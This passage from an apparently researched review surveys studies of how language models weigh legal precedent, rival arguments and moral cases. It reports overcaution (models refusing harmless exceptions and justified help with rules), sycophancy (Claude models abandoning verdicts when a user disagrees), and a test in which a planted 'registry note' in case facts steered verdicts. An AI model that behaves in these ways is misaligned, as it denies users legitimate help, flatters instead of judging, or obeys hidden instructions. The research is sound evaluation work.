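The smaller models nearly always named the article they had been asked about, but changed their verdict in only 31.0% (Qwen3-14B) to 58.6% (Llama 3.1 8B) of cases. Llama 3.3 70B, the largest model, changed its verdict in 40.0% of cases, and a 14-billion-parameter model trained for legal reasoning did so in 33.3%. Sadhu and colleagues conclude that a model's naming an authority is poor evidence that its verdict depends on that authority.

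That range is hard to interpret by itself, because even a perfect model might not change its verdict in every case. The Court had found a violation of Article 8 in 15 of the 30 cases and no violation in the other 15. If none of the 30 involved a violation of Article 3, a perfect model would answer "no violation" to every question about Article 3 and so would change its verdict in exactly half of the cases.

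The researchers therefore ran a fairer test on cases where the Court's record gives opposite answers for the two articles. A model that gets both questions right must change its verdict every time. The five models they tested changed theirs in 21.4% to 53.3% of cases. Tossing a coin for each question would produce a change half the time, so none of the five did clearly better than chance. The overall result is poor, though the samples are small and the differences between models mean little.

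The scores don't show whether the models ignored the article, because a model that analyzed Article 3 carefully but wrongly found a violation would score the same as one that never considered it. Rewording the question without changing its meaning altered the verdict in only 13.8% to 23.3% of cases, which suggests the models did respond to the article to some extent. They may have interpreted it too poorly to respond in the right direction.

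Sadhu and colleagues also hid a false "registry note" in the facts, instructing the model to find a violation. The note changed the verdict in 18.5% to 41.4% of cases, which is far too often for a court whose parties write the documents. The output matched the instruction in 73.3% to 96.4% of cases, but the models would have found a violation in many of those cases anyway.

### When the verdict should stay the same

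In another test, Sadhu and colleagues gave the models an extract from an American judgment and asked which of five statements described the holding of a case it cited. They then replaced the cited case's name with "Doe v. Roe". The models changed their answer at most 21.7% of the time, and one never did. An unchanged answer is usually right here, because the surrounding text still described the same legal point. The researchers accept that the citation may have been redundant, and treat this test as weaker evidence than the others.

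A verdict can also rightly stay the same when the substance of a precedent changes. Suppose a researcher reverses the result of precedent A in the recipe dispute, so that the firm in A lost despite the bribe. The new firm has a weaker claim than that firm, so the rival must win if A is binding.

A model that found for the firm both times would have failed to follow the reversed precedent. A model that found for the rival both times would have made no mistake, because the original A left the court free to decide either way. Its reasons should still change, because the reversed precedent makes that verdict compulsory. Counting changed verdicts would not show whether they did.

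For each pair of prompts, a researcher needs to work out whether the law requires, allows or forbids a different result. Only pairs where the law requires a different result can show that a model is ignoring precedent. Pairs where the law forbids one, such as when the same case is given a new name, show whether the model is reacting to legally irrelevant details.

### One governing rule and two plausible precedents

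GPT-5 never missed a change of governing law in the accident case, while the small open models in the audit did no better than chance on the human rights cases. Some of this gap must come from differences between the models, because the audited models are far smaller than GPT-5, and even the larger models tested on the accident case scored anywhere from 50% to 100%.

The tasks also differ in how much weighing they require. Each version of the accident case had one governing doctrine, and once a model had found it, two facts about places settled the answer. In freedom of assembly cases, a court must weigh a protest against interests such as public order, and precedents may support either side. GPT-5 made no mistakes on the accident case but got between 54% and 85% of the assembly cases right, depending on its reasoning setting and whether it was given similar passages as well as the facts.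 The Court had a fuller record than the short summaries given to the model, so some answers counted as errors may have been reasonable on the facts supplied.

None of these experiments gave a model two sound precedents that supported opposite outcomes and then varied one of them. The war crimes appeal comes closest, because its precedent was weak enough for a judge to resist, but GPT-4o followed it anyway. Following precedent would not settle a dispute between rival analogies, since there would be a precedent on each side.

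## Judging rival arguments in hard cases

In some disputes, competent lawyers can build a good argument for either side from existing cases, and experienced judges disagree about which is better. Researchers have used these disagreements to test how language models decide when the law does not clearly favour one party.

### Why split decisions count as hard

The federal courts of appeals, one level below the United States Supreme Court, usually hear cases in panels of three judges. When a panel splits two to one, one judge writes for the majority and another writes a dissent. Both work from the same record and the same law but reach opposite results. This is good evidence that an expert could reasonably find for either party, but not proof, because the dissenting judge may have made a mistake.

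Split decisions are a poor standard for grading a model's verdicts. The majority's result becomes law, but a model that reaches the dissent's result still agrees with a federal judge. Researchers have therefore concentrated on whether a model's verdict stays the same when nothing relevant has changed, and on how much it depends on the advocates' skill.

### One question asked twenty times

Blair-Stanek and Van Durme started from 500 split decisions of the federal courts of appeals in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (2025). They left out very short cases, which tend to depend on procedure, and very long ones. OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, condensed each case into three paragraphs of facts and one paragraph of argument for each side. It also changed the parties' names, because the models had almost certainly seen the original opinions in training.

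One question concerns a Colorado statute that closed certain records of traffic and alcohol charges to anyone who wanted to use them to solicit business. A law partnership and the director of a treatment programme, who had used the records to send advertising, challenged the statute. The two sides draw rival analogies to earlier cases. The state's side relies on *Houchins v. KQED*, which held that the Constitution does not guarantee access to all government information. The other side relies on *Press-Enterprise* and *Globe Newspaper*, which recognised a constitutional interest in open criminal proceedings, and on decisions that protect advertising by lawyers.

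The researchers put every question to three models 20 times in identical words. They set the temperature, which controls the randomness in a model's choice of words, to zero. They called a model unstable on a question if even one of its 20 verdicts differed from the rest. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was unstable on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o on 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 50.4%. On the Colorado question, GPT-4o's verdicts split 12 to 8, Claude's 11 to 9 and Gemini's 10 to 10. o1, whose temperature users could not lower, was unstable on 14 of the 50 questions the researchers could afford to give it.

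These percentages can be misleading, because a question counts as unstable even if the model found for the same party 19 times out of 20. Many of GPT-4o's and Gemini's unstable questions were close to that level of consistency. The researchers don't know why a model's answers vary at temperature zero, but it may be because computers round numbers slightly differently when they add them in a different order.

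A legal expert read pairs of answers in which the same model had found for opposite parties, and judged none of the analysis unsound. The answers in each pair differed in how they weighed the interests. On the Colorado question, the verdict depended on whether the models thought the restriction went further than necessary. Two judges can properly disagree about that, but litigants would have reason to complain if one judge might have decided the same case either way. The paper recounts that Virginia's Supreme Court removed a judge from the bench for settling a custody dispute by tossing a coin.

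GPT-4o agreed with the real court 54% of the time, Claude 53% and Gemini 46%. None of these scores clearly differs from guessing, because the margin of error with 500 questions is about four percentage points. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme treat the scores as significantly different from chance, but they get a margin of one point by counting 20 answers to the same question as 20 separate pieces of evidence. The models agreed with each other much more often, between 70% and 79% of the time. They may share habits from similar training, or o1's summaries may have made one side look stronger even though o1 was instructed to present both sides equally.

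How consistently models answer depends heavily on the kind of question. The National Law Review's *Same Question, Different Answers* (2025) describes a test in which GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 repeated each legal task 1,000 times. They were 97% to 100% consistent on multiple-choice questions of legal knowledge, but only 17% to 61% consistent on complex tasks that applied the law to new facts. The test required both the reasoning and the outcome to match, so not every mismatch was a change of outcome. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) reports that GPT-5 gave the same answer all five times on 97.4% of the questions in an official law school admission test. Those questions have one right answer, so the result is weak evidence of how consistent the model would be on cases that split judges.

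### Twenty judges and four advocates

A stable model's verdicts might still not depend on the parties' arguments. Oisin Suttle, a law professor at Maynooth University, and David Lillis, a computer scientist at University College Dublin, therefore tested how much legal arguments change a model's verdict, and presented their results in June 2026. Suttle explains in the Law Society of Ireland's magazine that a fair judge must hear both sides and be open to persuasion, but that a judge who is too easily persuaded favours whoever can afford the better advocate. The American Arbitration Association already offers a service in which an AI system leads and a human reviews its work.

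Suttle and Lillis chose 15 split decisions from the Irish Supreme Court, the Court of Appeal of England and Wales, and the United States federal courts of appeals. GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro acted as advocates. Each model wrote ten arguments of up to 300 words for each side of every case, for a total of 1,200 across the four models. Each wrote half of its arguments from only the facts and the central legal question, and the other half after also reading a summary of the arguments made in the real case.

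The judges were 20 model configurations, mostly pairs that used the same model at two levels of reasoning. The models ranged from GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro to small open models such as Qwen3-8B. In each of the 24,000 trials, a judge read the facts, the legal question and an argument for each side, written by different advocates, and named the winner.

Suttle and Lillis could not say which party ought to win, so they measured how much the verdicts depended on which model had argued for whom. Every advocate appeared at random on either side of every case. If the arguments made no difference, each would win about half its trials. For two advocates who meet in *n* trials and win *m*₁ and *m*₂ of them, pairwise persuadability is:

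*p*₂ = |*m*₁ − *m*₂| / 2*n*

Suppose GPT-5.1 wins 75 of 100 trials against GPT-4o. The difference between 75 and 25 is 50, and dividing it by 200 gives 0.25, which is how far the stronger advocate's win rate of 0.75 exceeds 0.5. The measure runs from 0, when the advocates win equally often, to 0.5, when one always wins. Suttle and Lillis also averaged it over all six pairs of advocates and call the result population persuadability.

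That average ranged from 0.08 to 0.20, so the stronger advocate in a typical pair won between 58% and 70% of the time. The gap was usually widest between GPT-5.1 and GPT-4o. When the strongest advocate faced the weakest, it won 63% of trials before the least persuadable judge and over 90% before the most persuadable, the non-reasoning version of DeepSeek 3.1. The lowest averages are slightly inflated because the formula ignores which advocate won more often, so chance differences never cancel out. With about 100 trials per pair, a judge that chose at random would score about 0.04 rather than zero.

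There is no comparable figure for humans. Suttle points out that nobody knows whether the models are more persuadable than judges, because finding out would require experiments on judges.

### Two reasons for a low score

GPT-5 nano with minimal reasoning had the lowest persuadability of the 20, but that doesn't show that it would judge a tribunal's cases independently. A judge can get a low score because it assesses the case itself and reaches the same verdict whoever is arguing. It can get the same score because it can't tell a strong argument from a weak one, so its verdicts are close to random and no advocate can gain an advantage.

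Suttle and Lillis first tested whether a judge clearly favored one party in each case, whoever represented that party. A judge with its own view should do so in most of the 15 cases. Claude Haiku 4.5 without extended reasoning did so in 14 when the advocates had only the facts. GPT-5 nano did so in eight, and in only six when the advocates had also seen the real arguments. In five of those six, it favored the party that the paper lists second, which had lost the real case. This could reflect a mistaken view of the law or a tendency to choose whichever party comes second.

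### Reversing the parties

To separate those possibilities, Suttle and Lillis repeated the trials between GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 with the parties and their arguments in the opposite order. They chose this pair because the two models' arguments differed most in persuasiveness, which should make position matter least. The order of the parties has no legal significance, so the same party should win both times. But the winner changed in 11% to 58% of trials, depending on the judge.

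When the winner changes, the model has picked either whichever argument came first both times or whichever came second both times. The middle columns show how often each happened for seven of the judges, calculated from the published rates. The last column shows how often a model gave its usual verdict on a case when it saw no arguments.

| Judge | Winner changed | Chose first place twice | Chose second place twice | Usual verdict, no arguments |
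|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, more reasoning | 11.2% | 6.9% | 4.3% | 92% |
| GPT-5.1, medium reasoning | 17.2% | 9.5% | 7.8% | 93% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, more reasoning | 18.1% | 2.6% | 15.5% | 97% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, reasoning | 21.6% | 1.7% | 19.8% | 89% |
| DeepSeek 3.1, reasoning | 24.1% | 19.0% | 5.2% | 88% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 35.4% | 3.0% | 32.4% | 88% |
| GPT-5 nano, minimal reasoning | 57.8% | 30.2% | 27.6% | 72% |

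Swapping the order of the parties changed GPT-5 nano's verdict more often than any other judge's, but the model had almost no positional bias. Its changed verdicts favored the party listed first about as often as the party listed second, so the party listed first won 51.3% of its trials. A researcher who looked only at that figure would think the model almost perfectly fair and miss how often its verdict depended on the order. Mistral Small changed its verdict much less often, but when it did, it nearly always chose the party listed second.

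Suttle and Lillis report significant positional bias in eight configurations, three favouring the first party and five the second, but their table supports only seven. The eighth is Gemini 3 Pro, which Google withdrew before this test. Its replacement, Gemini 3.1 Pro, chose the first party 51.3% of the time, which is well within the range expected by chance.

On the other hand, their statistical test may have missed some bias. It counts every verdict, including the many that stayed the same when the order changed, and these dilute the effect of position. Claude Sonnet 4.5 narrowly passed as unbiased. But its rates imply that the winner changed in 21 of 116 trials, and that in 18 of those 21 it chose whoever came second. If position made no difference, so uneven a split would occur less than 1% of the time. (The trials reuse the same 15 cases, so the true odds are somewhat less extreme.)

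Claude Haiku 4.5 shows the same preference for the second option outside law. *BayesJudge* (2026) had it choose between pairs of answers, with each pair shown in both orders. It picked the same position both times in 795 cases, and in 794 of them that was the second position. Changing the order or wording also alters models' verdicts on moral dilemmas.

### How much of the change is ordinary inconsistency?

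A model may also change its verdict when the prompt stays the same. Suttle and Lillis therefore compared the order test with the last column of the table and concluded that, in almost all cases, reversing the order caused substantially more variation than the models showed with an unchanged prompt.

For some of the best models, the comparison doesn't support this. If a model gives its usual verdict 92% of the time, two runs can disagree more than 8% of the time, because either run may be the unusual one. If the model is equally unsure about every case, two runs will disagree with probability 2 × 0.92 × 0.08, or 14.7%. Gemini 3.1 Pro changed its winner in 11.2% of trials, so ordinary inconsistency could explain all of those changes. The same is true of four other configurations, including GPT-5.1 on low reasoning. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, inconsistency could explain changes in at most 5.8% of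 trials, but the winner changed in 18.1%.

Even this comparison is rough, because the last column comes from prompts without arguments. A model's verdicts may be more or less consistent when the prompt includes a good argument for each side. Running the full prompt several times with the arguments in one order and several times in reverse would measure the effect of order directly.

*Jagged Judges* (2026), from researchers at Meta, includes tests of repetition and order on nine newer models, though none of the tasks is legal. The models made judgments such as whether a chatbot's reply was safe or whether a person had written a text. Reversing two opposing arguments changed the verdict in 1.9% (GPT-5.4) to 6.4% (Gemini 3 Flash) of cases. Those rates are far below the ones for appeals. Better models may be one reason, but the tasks may be another, since half used a five-point scale on which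 small movements did not count and most had an established right answer. The models also gave up their verdicts more readily under pressure on items that had divided human annotators, which suggests that some of the instability comes from the question itself.

### Hearing one side only

Suttle and Lillis then gave the judges a one-sided version of the task. Each model first decided a case from the facts and the legal question. It then received an argument by GPT-5.1, the strongest advocate, for the party it had decided against. In one condition, the argument came in a fresh prompt that did not mention the earlier decision. In the other, it came as the user's reply in the original conversation, which included the model's earlier answer.

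The next table compares the share of trials in which each model changed its decision with its average persuadability when it heard both sides.

| Judge | Persuadability, both sides heard | Changed, fresh prompt | Changed, own answer shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Pro, more reasoning | 0.11 | 7% | 10% |
| GPT-5.1, medium reasoning | 0.11 | 17% | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, more reasoning | 0.10 | 11% | 55% |
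| Claude Haiku 4.5, no reasoning | 0.13 | 29% | 88% |
| DeepSeek 3.1, no reasoning | 0.19 | 76% | 59% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 0.12 | 75% | 90% |
| GPT-5 nano, minimal reasoning | 0.09 | 82% | 77% |

(The Gemini row combines version 3 in the first column with 3.1 in the others.)

GPT-5 nano and Gemini Pro showed similarly low persuadability when both sides argued. When a fresh prompt contained only one argument, it changed 82% of GPT-5 nano's decisions but only 7% of Gemini's, which is no more than Gemini's answers vary anyway. GPT-5 nano accepted almost any unopposed argument but could not reliably pick the stronger of two, so its low persuadability did not come from holding firm views.

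Changing a decision in this test can be reasonable. Appeal judges disagreed on these cases, and a judge who has just heard a good argument from only one party has some reason to lean toward that party. The results mainly show how much less one party's argument sways a model when the model also hears from the other party.

Showing Claude models their own earlier answer made them more likely to abandon it, by between 31 and 59 percentage points across four configurations. Suttle and Lillis had expected the opposite, since judges are usually somewhat attached to a decision they have announced. GPT-5.1 and the large open models did become slightly firmer. Suttle and Lillis attribute the Claude result to sycophancy, because in the conversation the argument comes from a user who evidently disagrees. With two advocates, there is no single user to please, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 was among the least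 persuadable judges.

That explanation fits the figures, but the two prompts differ in more than whether a user disagrees. A model may also treat a reply that argues against its answer as a sign that the answer was wrong. Presenting the earlier decision as another judge's and the argument as an appeal would help separate these explanations. A lawyer who asks Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a view and then argues with it should not treat a changed answer as confirmation that the argument is right.

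### What made an argument win

Persuadability is partly a virtue in a judge if better legal content wins, but mostly a danger if polish does. Suttle and Lillis tested whether content matters by matching an advocate against a copy of itself, where one copy had read the real arguments and the other only the facts. Across two advocates and four judges, the better-informed copy won more often in all eight match-ups, but usually by a small margin, with win rates from 51% to 68%. Legal content therefore seems to matter somewhat, though the test can't show how much of the rest of an advocate's persuasiveness comes from style.

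The comparison between countries is weaker evidence. Most judges were more persuadable on American cases than on Irish ones, as one would expect if they responded to legal content and knew American law better. But there were only 15 cases in all, and the American ones may have left more room for argument.

Judge models also differed in how often they chose the side that made more separate points. Qwen3-8B with reasoning chose that side 59% of the time, while Gemini 3 Pro on its lower reasoning setting chose it only 43% of the time.

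The researchers next sorted the arguments into four types: the words of the law, its purpose, its fit with the wider legal system, and precedent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled the first, last and main argument in each submission. Submissions that relied mainly on the words of the law did best. The odds of winning were about 22% lower for those that relied mainly on precedent and about 35% lower for those that relied mainly on purpose, which did worst. But the odds were about 26% higher for submissions that opened with a precedent rather than the text.

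Suttle and Lillis warn against reading these figures as advice. An advocate with a clear statute on their side will quote it, while one without may only be able to argue from purpose. A weak case may therefore lead to the purpose argument, rather than the argument weakening the case. An advocate who opens with a precedent also probably has a good one.

GPT-5.1 won most often and also relied on text more than the other advocates did, so the apparent advantage of relying on text may come from some other quality of GPT-5.1's writing. The labels are also uncertain. Claude's choice of main argument matched the researchers' reference labels in only half of a sample of 50, although the researchers thought both labels were reasonable in most of the disagreements they reviewed.

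### Two lawyers, two opinions

GPT-5.1 was the stronger advocate only in the sense that the judge models ruled for it more often. To see whether lawyers would agree, Suttle and Lillis showed two law graduates 180 pairs of arguments and asked which argument in each pair was more likely to persuade a judge. Both arguments in a pair were for the same side of the same case.

They agreed on 100 of the 180 pairs. Two people choosing at random would agree on about 90. Cohen's kappa was 0.116, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

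Both graduates and the judge models ranked GPT-5.1 highest. Neither graduate ranked GPT-4o lowest, although the judge models consistently found it the least persuasive. One graduate put Gemini 3 Pro clearly last, and the other saw little difference between Gemini, Claude and GPT-4o. The models may have responded to qualities that lawyers do not value, or noticed real weaknesses that the graduates missed. The study can't show which, because it had only two annotators and they barely agreed with each other. Models and people also interpret legal texts differently. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) found at best a moderate correlation between their interpretations.

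The low agreement limits what anyone can conclude from persuadability. A model judge that sides with GPT-5.1 nine times in ten may be recognising better arguments or responding to a writing style that other models also rate highly. Three of the four advocates also served as judges, so some may have favoured prose like their own. Experienced human judges would be a better standard than two graduates, but the cases are split decisions, on which experienced judges have already disagreed.

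### When the rival arguments are precedents

Precedent was the main argument in only about 5% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's and Gemini 3 Pro's submissions in these trials, and 8% of GPT-4o's. GPT-5.1 relied mainly on text or purpose in 70% of its submissions, which leaves at most 30% for precedent and the wider legal system together. Trials that set one precedent against another must have been rare. The results therefore show how models respond to competing legal arguments in general, but provide very little evidence of how they weigh rival analogies.

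Advocates also had only 300 words, which was enough to name a precedent and claim that it applied but left little space to set out its facts, compare them with the new case and answer an obvious distinction. The judges received no text of the cited decisions, so they had to rely on memory or on the advocate's description. Suttle and Lillis did not evaluate the quality of the judges' decisions, so it is unclear whether a judge that rejected a precedent had found a significant distinction or merely preferred the other side's prose.

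For Gemini 3 Pro at both reasoning levels and GPT-5.1 on medium reasoning, opening with a precedent was associated with losing more often, the reverse of the overall pattern. This result deserves a follow-up. These models are among the strongest judges in the study, and they may have rejected flawed precedents that weaker models accepted. Alternatively, the advocates may have led with precedent in cases where these models already favored the other side. *Legal Research Bench* (2026), a test of AI research agents, gives some evidence that competing authorities are hard even for newer systems. Answers met every grading criterion on 20.4% of the questions that required reconciling several authorities, some of them conflicting, compared with 29.9% of the rest.

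The Colorado question from the earlier study would make a better test, because it already has precedents on both sides. A researcher could remove *Houchins* from the state's argument, or replace it with a decision that is easier to distinguish, and leave everything else unchanged. Each version would need many runs, because GPT-4o's verdicts on the original wording split 12 to 8, and a single changed verdict would not show that the precedent mattered.

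## Comparing moral cases

Removing *Houchins* from one side's argument is a clean test because a court has settled what *Houchins* decided. No ruling settles whether Maya's friends were right to excuse her for stopping at the road accident, and her friends can still change their minds.

Friends who agree about Maya may disagree about why. One may think the stranger's injury excused her, and another that she deserved credit for setting out in good faith. These reasons lead to opposite judgments of Priya, who also set out in good faith but met an old friend on the way and went for a drink. In law, a higher court could eventually choose between the two reasons, but in ordinary morality nobody has that authority.

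Some researchers score a model's answers against the majority view of ordinary people, some score them against philosophers' judgments, and some only check whether the answers are consistent with each other. A majority can be wrong, philosophers disagree, and a model can be perfectly consistent and still have terrible values.

### The switch and the footbridge

In the switch case, a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and you can pull a lever to send it down a side track, where it will kill one. In the footbridge case, you can save the five only by pushing a stranger off a bridge into the trolley's path. Many people would pull the lever but not push the stranger, although either act would kill one person to save five. Philippa Foot and Judith Jarvis Thomson made such cases famous between 1967 and 1985, and *A Comparative Analysis of Ethical and Safety Gaps in LLMs* (2025) credits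 them as the inspiration for its test questions.

Several accounts of the difference fit those two verdicts, so we need more cases to tell the accounts apart. Suppose a lever opens a trapdoor under the stranger on the bridge, so that nobody has to push. Or suppose the side track loops back towards the five, so that diverting the trolley saves them only because the one person's body stops it.

| Account of the difference | Switch | Footbridge | Trapdoor | Loop |
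|---|---|---|---|---|
| You may redirect a threat but not throw someone in front of it | Allowed | Wrong | Wrong | Allowed |
| You may not use a person as a means | Allowed | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| You may not kill by direct physical force | Allowed | Wrong | Allowed | Allowed |
| Only the number of deaths matters | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

*Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models* (2025) put the two standard cases to eight models. Seven would pull the lever and one declined to choose. Six refused to push, one declined to choose, and Gemini would push. The paper concludes that the models reproduced the moral significance people attach to personal force and intention. The verdicts alone can't show this, because the first three accounts in the table give the same verdicts on both cases. The models' reasons don't always help either. Meta AI's model would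 pull the lever to minimise harm, but refused to push because one should not actively kill. Pulling the lever also actively kills someone, so that reason does not distinguish the cases.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave a better answer in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026). It refused to push the stranger because that would use them as a mere means, and it contrasted pushing with redirecting an existing threat. These two accounts give different verdicts on the loop case. Asking about that case next would show which account the model applies, if it applies either consistently.

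OpenAI's models have given different answers to the footbridge case. According to *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026), GPT-4o answered against pushing at least 97% of the time under every wording. The company's reasoning models answered in favor of pushing 43% to 71% of the time when the prompt described the scenario. Nobody can mark either result wrong without taking a side in the philosophical dispute. The cases also appear in many textbooks, so a model may repeat a well-known distinction without comparing the cases. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) calls this the "facsimile problem", a term from a recent roadmap for evaluating moral competence.

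### Exceptions to a rule

Less famous cases make a better test, especially if they differ in only one relevant fact. *When to Make Exceptions* (Jin, Levine and colleagues, 2022) uses 148 short scenarios about breaking three rules, with the majority view of American participants as the answer key. In one scenario, 88% of participants would let a diabetic who urgently needs sugar skip the queue in a deli. In another, only 5% would let a traveller whose flight leaves in three hours skip the queue at an airport.

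The third rule, invented for the study, bans jumping into a summer camp's pool with a big splash. In some scenarios the camp wants to protect children's paintings from water, and in others an art class from noise. One child is small enough to jump quietly but still makes a big splash. Her quietness matters only if the rule is meant to prevent noise, so a model has to work out the rule's purpose.

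OpenAI's InstructGPT (2022) matched the majority's judgment on 64% of the scenarios, while always forbidding the exception would have scored 61%. In nearly all of its mistakes, it forbade exceptions that people allowed. Asking it a series of questions about the rule's purpose and who would gain or lose made its errors less one-sided, but raised accuracy only to 66%. These scores are old, and there appears to be no published rerun on current models. *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?* (2022) also found that a simple rule such as "you may skip the queue if you don't want the main service" could not explain which exceptions people accepted.

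DosSantos DiSorbo, Ju and Aral (2025), in *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions*, compared 303 people with 13 models from 2024 and 2025, including o1, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They varied how badly an exception would break a policy. For example, 91% of people refused to deliver to an address 15 miles outside a shop's delivery radius, but 60% agreed to deliver to one 0.01 miles outside it. The models usually refused whatever the distance. OpenAI's models refused significantly more often than people in all 60 combinations of scenario and severity, Claude models in 58, Llama models in 55 and Gemini models in 48.

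In one scenario, a friend asks you to buy flour for a birthday cake and spend no more than $10, but the flour costs $10.01. Most of the people asked (92%) would buy it. GPT-4o, told to judge by consequences, refused because the friend might feel that you had ignored the instruction. That concern is valid, but GPT-4o gave it far more weight than the lack of a birthday cake. Training on 50 human decisions with explanations brought the decisions of OpenAI's models closer to people's, even in scenarios unlike the training examples.

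A company might still prefer a strict assistant. An employee can be held responsible for waiving a rule, and it could be expensive if thousands of copies of a model waived the same rule. The uniform refusals are harder to defend as moral judgments, because a penny matters less than several dollars.

Models of 2026 have also been reluctant to help people break rules. In *Blind Refusal*, Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) sent 18 model configurations 1,290 requests they had written for help getting around a rule. In some requests, the rule was fair and the user had no good excuse for breaking it. In the others, the rule was unjust, unfairly applied or imposed by an illegitimate authority, or the user had a compelling reason for an exception. The models gave usable help with 4% of the first group and 25% of the second. Grok 4 helped most often, with 58% of the second group, but also with a third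 of the first.

This test measures willingness to help, and a model can judge a rule unjust but still decline because the workaround is dangerous. The researchers' screening found that more than half of the requests with a good reason called for potentially dangerous knowledge. But the models also declined 60% of the requests with a good reason that did not call for such knowledge. GPT-5.4 graded the replies to all requests with a good reason and found that 57.5% discussed that reason. The true figure is probably lower, because human reviewers found that GPT-5.4 gave credit for such discussion too readily.

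*Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) isolates a single difference more tightly by testing 14 models on pairs of short descriptions, one of harm to other people and one of the same harm to oneself. The models' judgments responded more strongly to harm to others in 11 of 28 combinations of model and prompt, and more strongly to harm to oneself in none. Many models therefore treat who is harmed as relevant, though the test does not require them to argue from one case to another.

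Very few studies test rival moral analogies directly. No published test appears to give a model two judged cases and ask which of them a third resembles in the way that matters. Such a test could use Priya's case. A researcher could tell the model that the friends excused Maya but not Tom, and ask which of the two Priya is more like. The researcher could then add that the old friend Priya met had just lost her job and was in tears, which makes Priya more like Maya. The researcher could grade the model on whether the reason it gave for Maya also supports its answer about Priya, and whether its answer moves in the right direction when the facts change. This grading would not require deciding whether Priya deserves to be excused.

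### What humans and models each left out

To argue from one case to another, a reasoner first has to notice what might matter in each. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, June 2026) compared what people and models notice in 500 dilemmas from MoReBench. Philosophers had written 10 to 30 marking criteria for each dilemma, and strong models' essays had scored only about 60% to 75% when graded against them. Zhu and Lazar thought this unfair because nobody covers every relevant point in an essay, so they asked the models to write criteria too.

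On a sample of 100 dilemmas, lists from Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro covered 84% to 89% of what the philosophers listed. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, covered 86%, slightly more than Gemini 2.5 Pro. This is a reason for caution, because long lists of general points may score higher than lists that show insight into a particular dilemma.

Zhu and Lazar then looked for points that only the humans or only the models had raised. A program compared the wording of the human and model lists for all 500 dilemmas. To favour the humans, they kept the 100 dilemmas with the highest concentration of apparently human-only points. GPT-5.4 then read both lists for each dilemma, and a point counted only if both the program and GPT-5.4 identified it as missing from one side's list. Across 11 models, they counted 5,748 model-only points and 2,542 human-only points. For each model, that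 is about five model-only points and two human-only points per dilemma. The table shows the main categories.

| Kind of point | Only humans raised it | Only models raised it |
|---|---|---|
| Consequences, harm or benefit | 917 | 878 |
| Duties, rights or autonomy | 237 | 397 |
| Obligations of a role | 176 | 173 |
| Uncertainty and limited perspective | 285 | 829 |
| Practical wisdom or framing | 542 | 2,559 |

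Most of the models' lead comes from the last two rows, which include advice such as suggesting practical steps or linking reasons to the conclusion. Zhu and Lazar accept that some of this may not count as moral considerations. In the first three rows the totals are close, at 1,330 for humans and 1,448 for models. Since the subset favoured the humans, the models would probably do better on typical dilemmas. But the models also tended to write longer lists. GPT-5.4, which had the largest lead, averaged about 36 criteria per dilemma in another sample, compared with 23 for the philosophers. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the smallest lead, and its lists were about as long as the philosophers'.

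One dilemma concerns a journalist who is asked to celebrate a band whose singer faces credible allegations of misconduct. GPT-5.4 didn't mention that another journalist might write the article anyway or that the rest of the band may be blameless. The philosopher didn't mention the journalist's bias as a lifelong fan or the ongoing investigation. Either omission could change which earlier case seems closest. Across the subset, the models more often missed general duties and effects on careers and institutions, while the philosophers more often missed deception and threats to people's dignity.

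### Naming a consideration and weighing it

A driver who has promised to help a friend move house may pass a road accident knowing that a stranger is hurt. This driver has noticed both the promise and the injury but has given the promise too much weight. A list of the considerations the driver noticed would not reveal the mistake.

Zhu and Lazar say that models can both identify and weigh considerations, but their evidence for weighing is weaker. They had GPT-5.4 rewrite the 44% of human criteria that it judged too specific, with Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewing the changes, and the average essay score rose from 71% to 89%. One original criterion required an essay to explain that refusing medication would leave a therapist without a clear way forward. The new version only required it to address the practical implications of refusing. An essay can address them and still give them the wrong weight.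 After the rewrite, the small Gemma 3 4B scored 89% and GPT-5.4 scored 90%, so the revised test barely separates weak models from strong ones.

*Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) scored weighting separately. Six models from 2024 and early 2025 listed the relevant features of a dilemma and divided 100 points among them. Members of the public, who had no answer key, then compared the models' answers with each other and with answers from people. On dilemmas from published research, GPT-4o, o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet beat the human answers on weighting. On new scenarios that buried the relevant facts among irrelevant ones, no model beat the human answers, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash did worse than them. Based on its result, Claude's weighting would be expected to win about 42% of comparisons with the human answer. Philosophers did no better than other people.

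The raters may not have separated the two skills. In the second experiment, Claude's score relative to humans was −0.35 for identifying features and −0.34 for weighting them, and Gemini and DeepSeek also scored about the same on both skills. A rater who disliked a model's list of features would tend to dislike its weights too. Kilov and colleagues recommend giving everyone the same starting material at each stage, which would solve this problem.

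Newer models name relevant features more steadily. Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, added irrelevant stories, details or old chats to 1,000 scenarios and gave them to eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The features each model listed with and without the additions had an average similarity of 0.80 to 0.86, compared with about 0.61 for unrelated scenarios. The models were therefore not just repeating one generic list, but the test did not ask how much each feature mattered. (Irrelevant changes to the narration or the format of a prompt can still change a model's verdict.)

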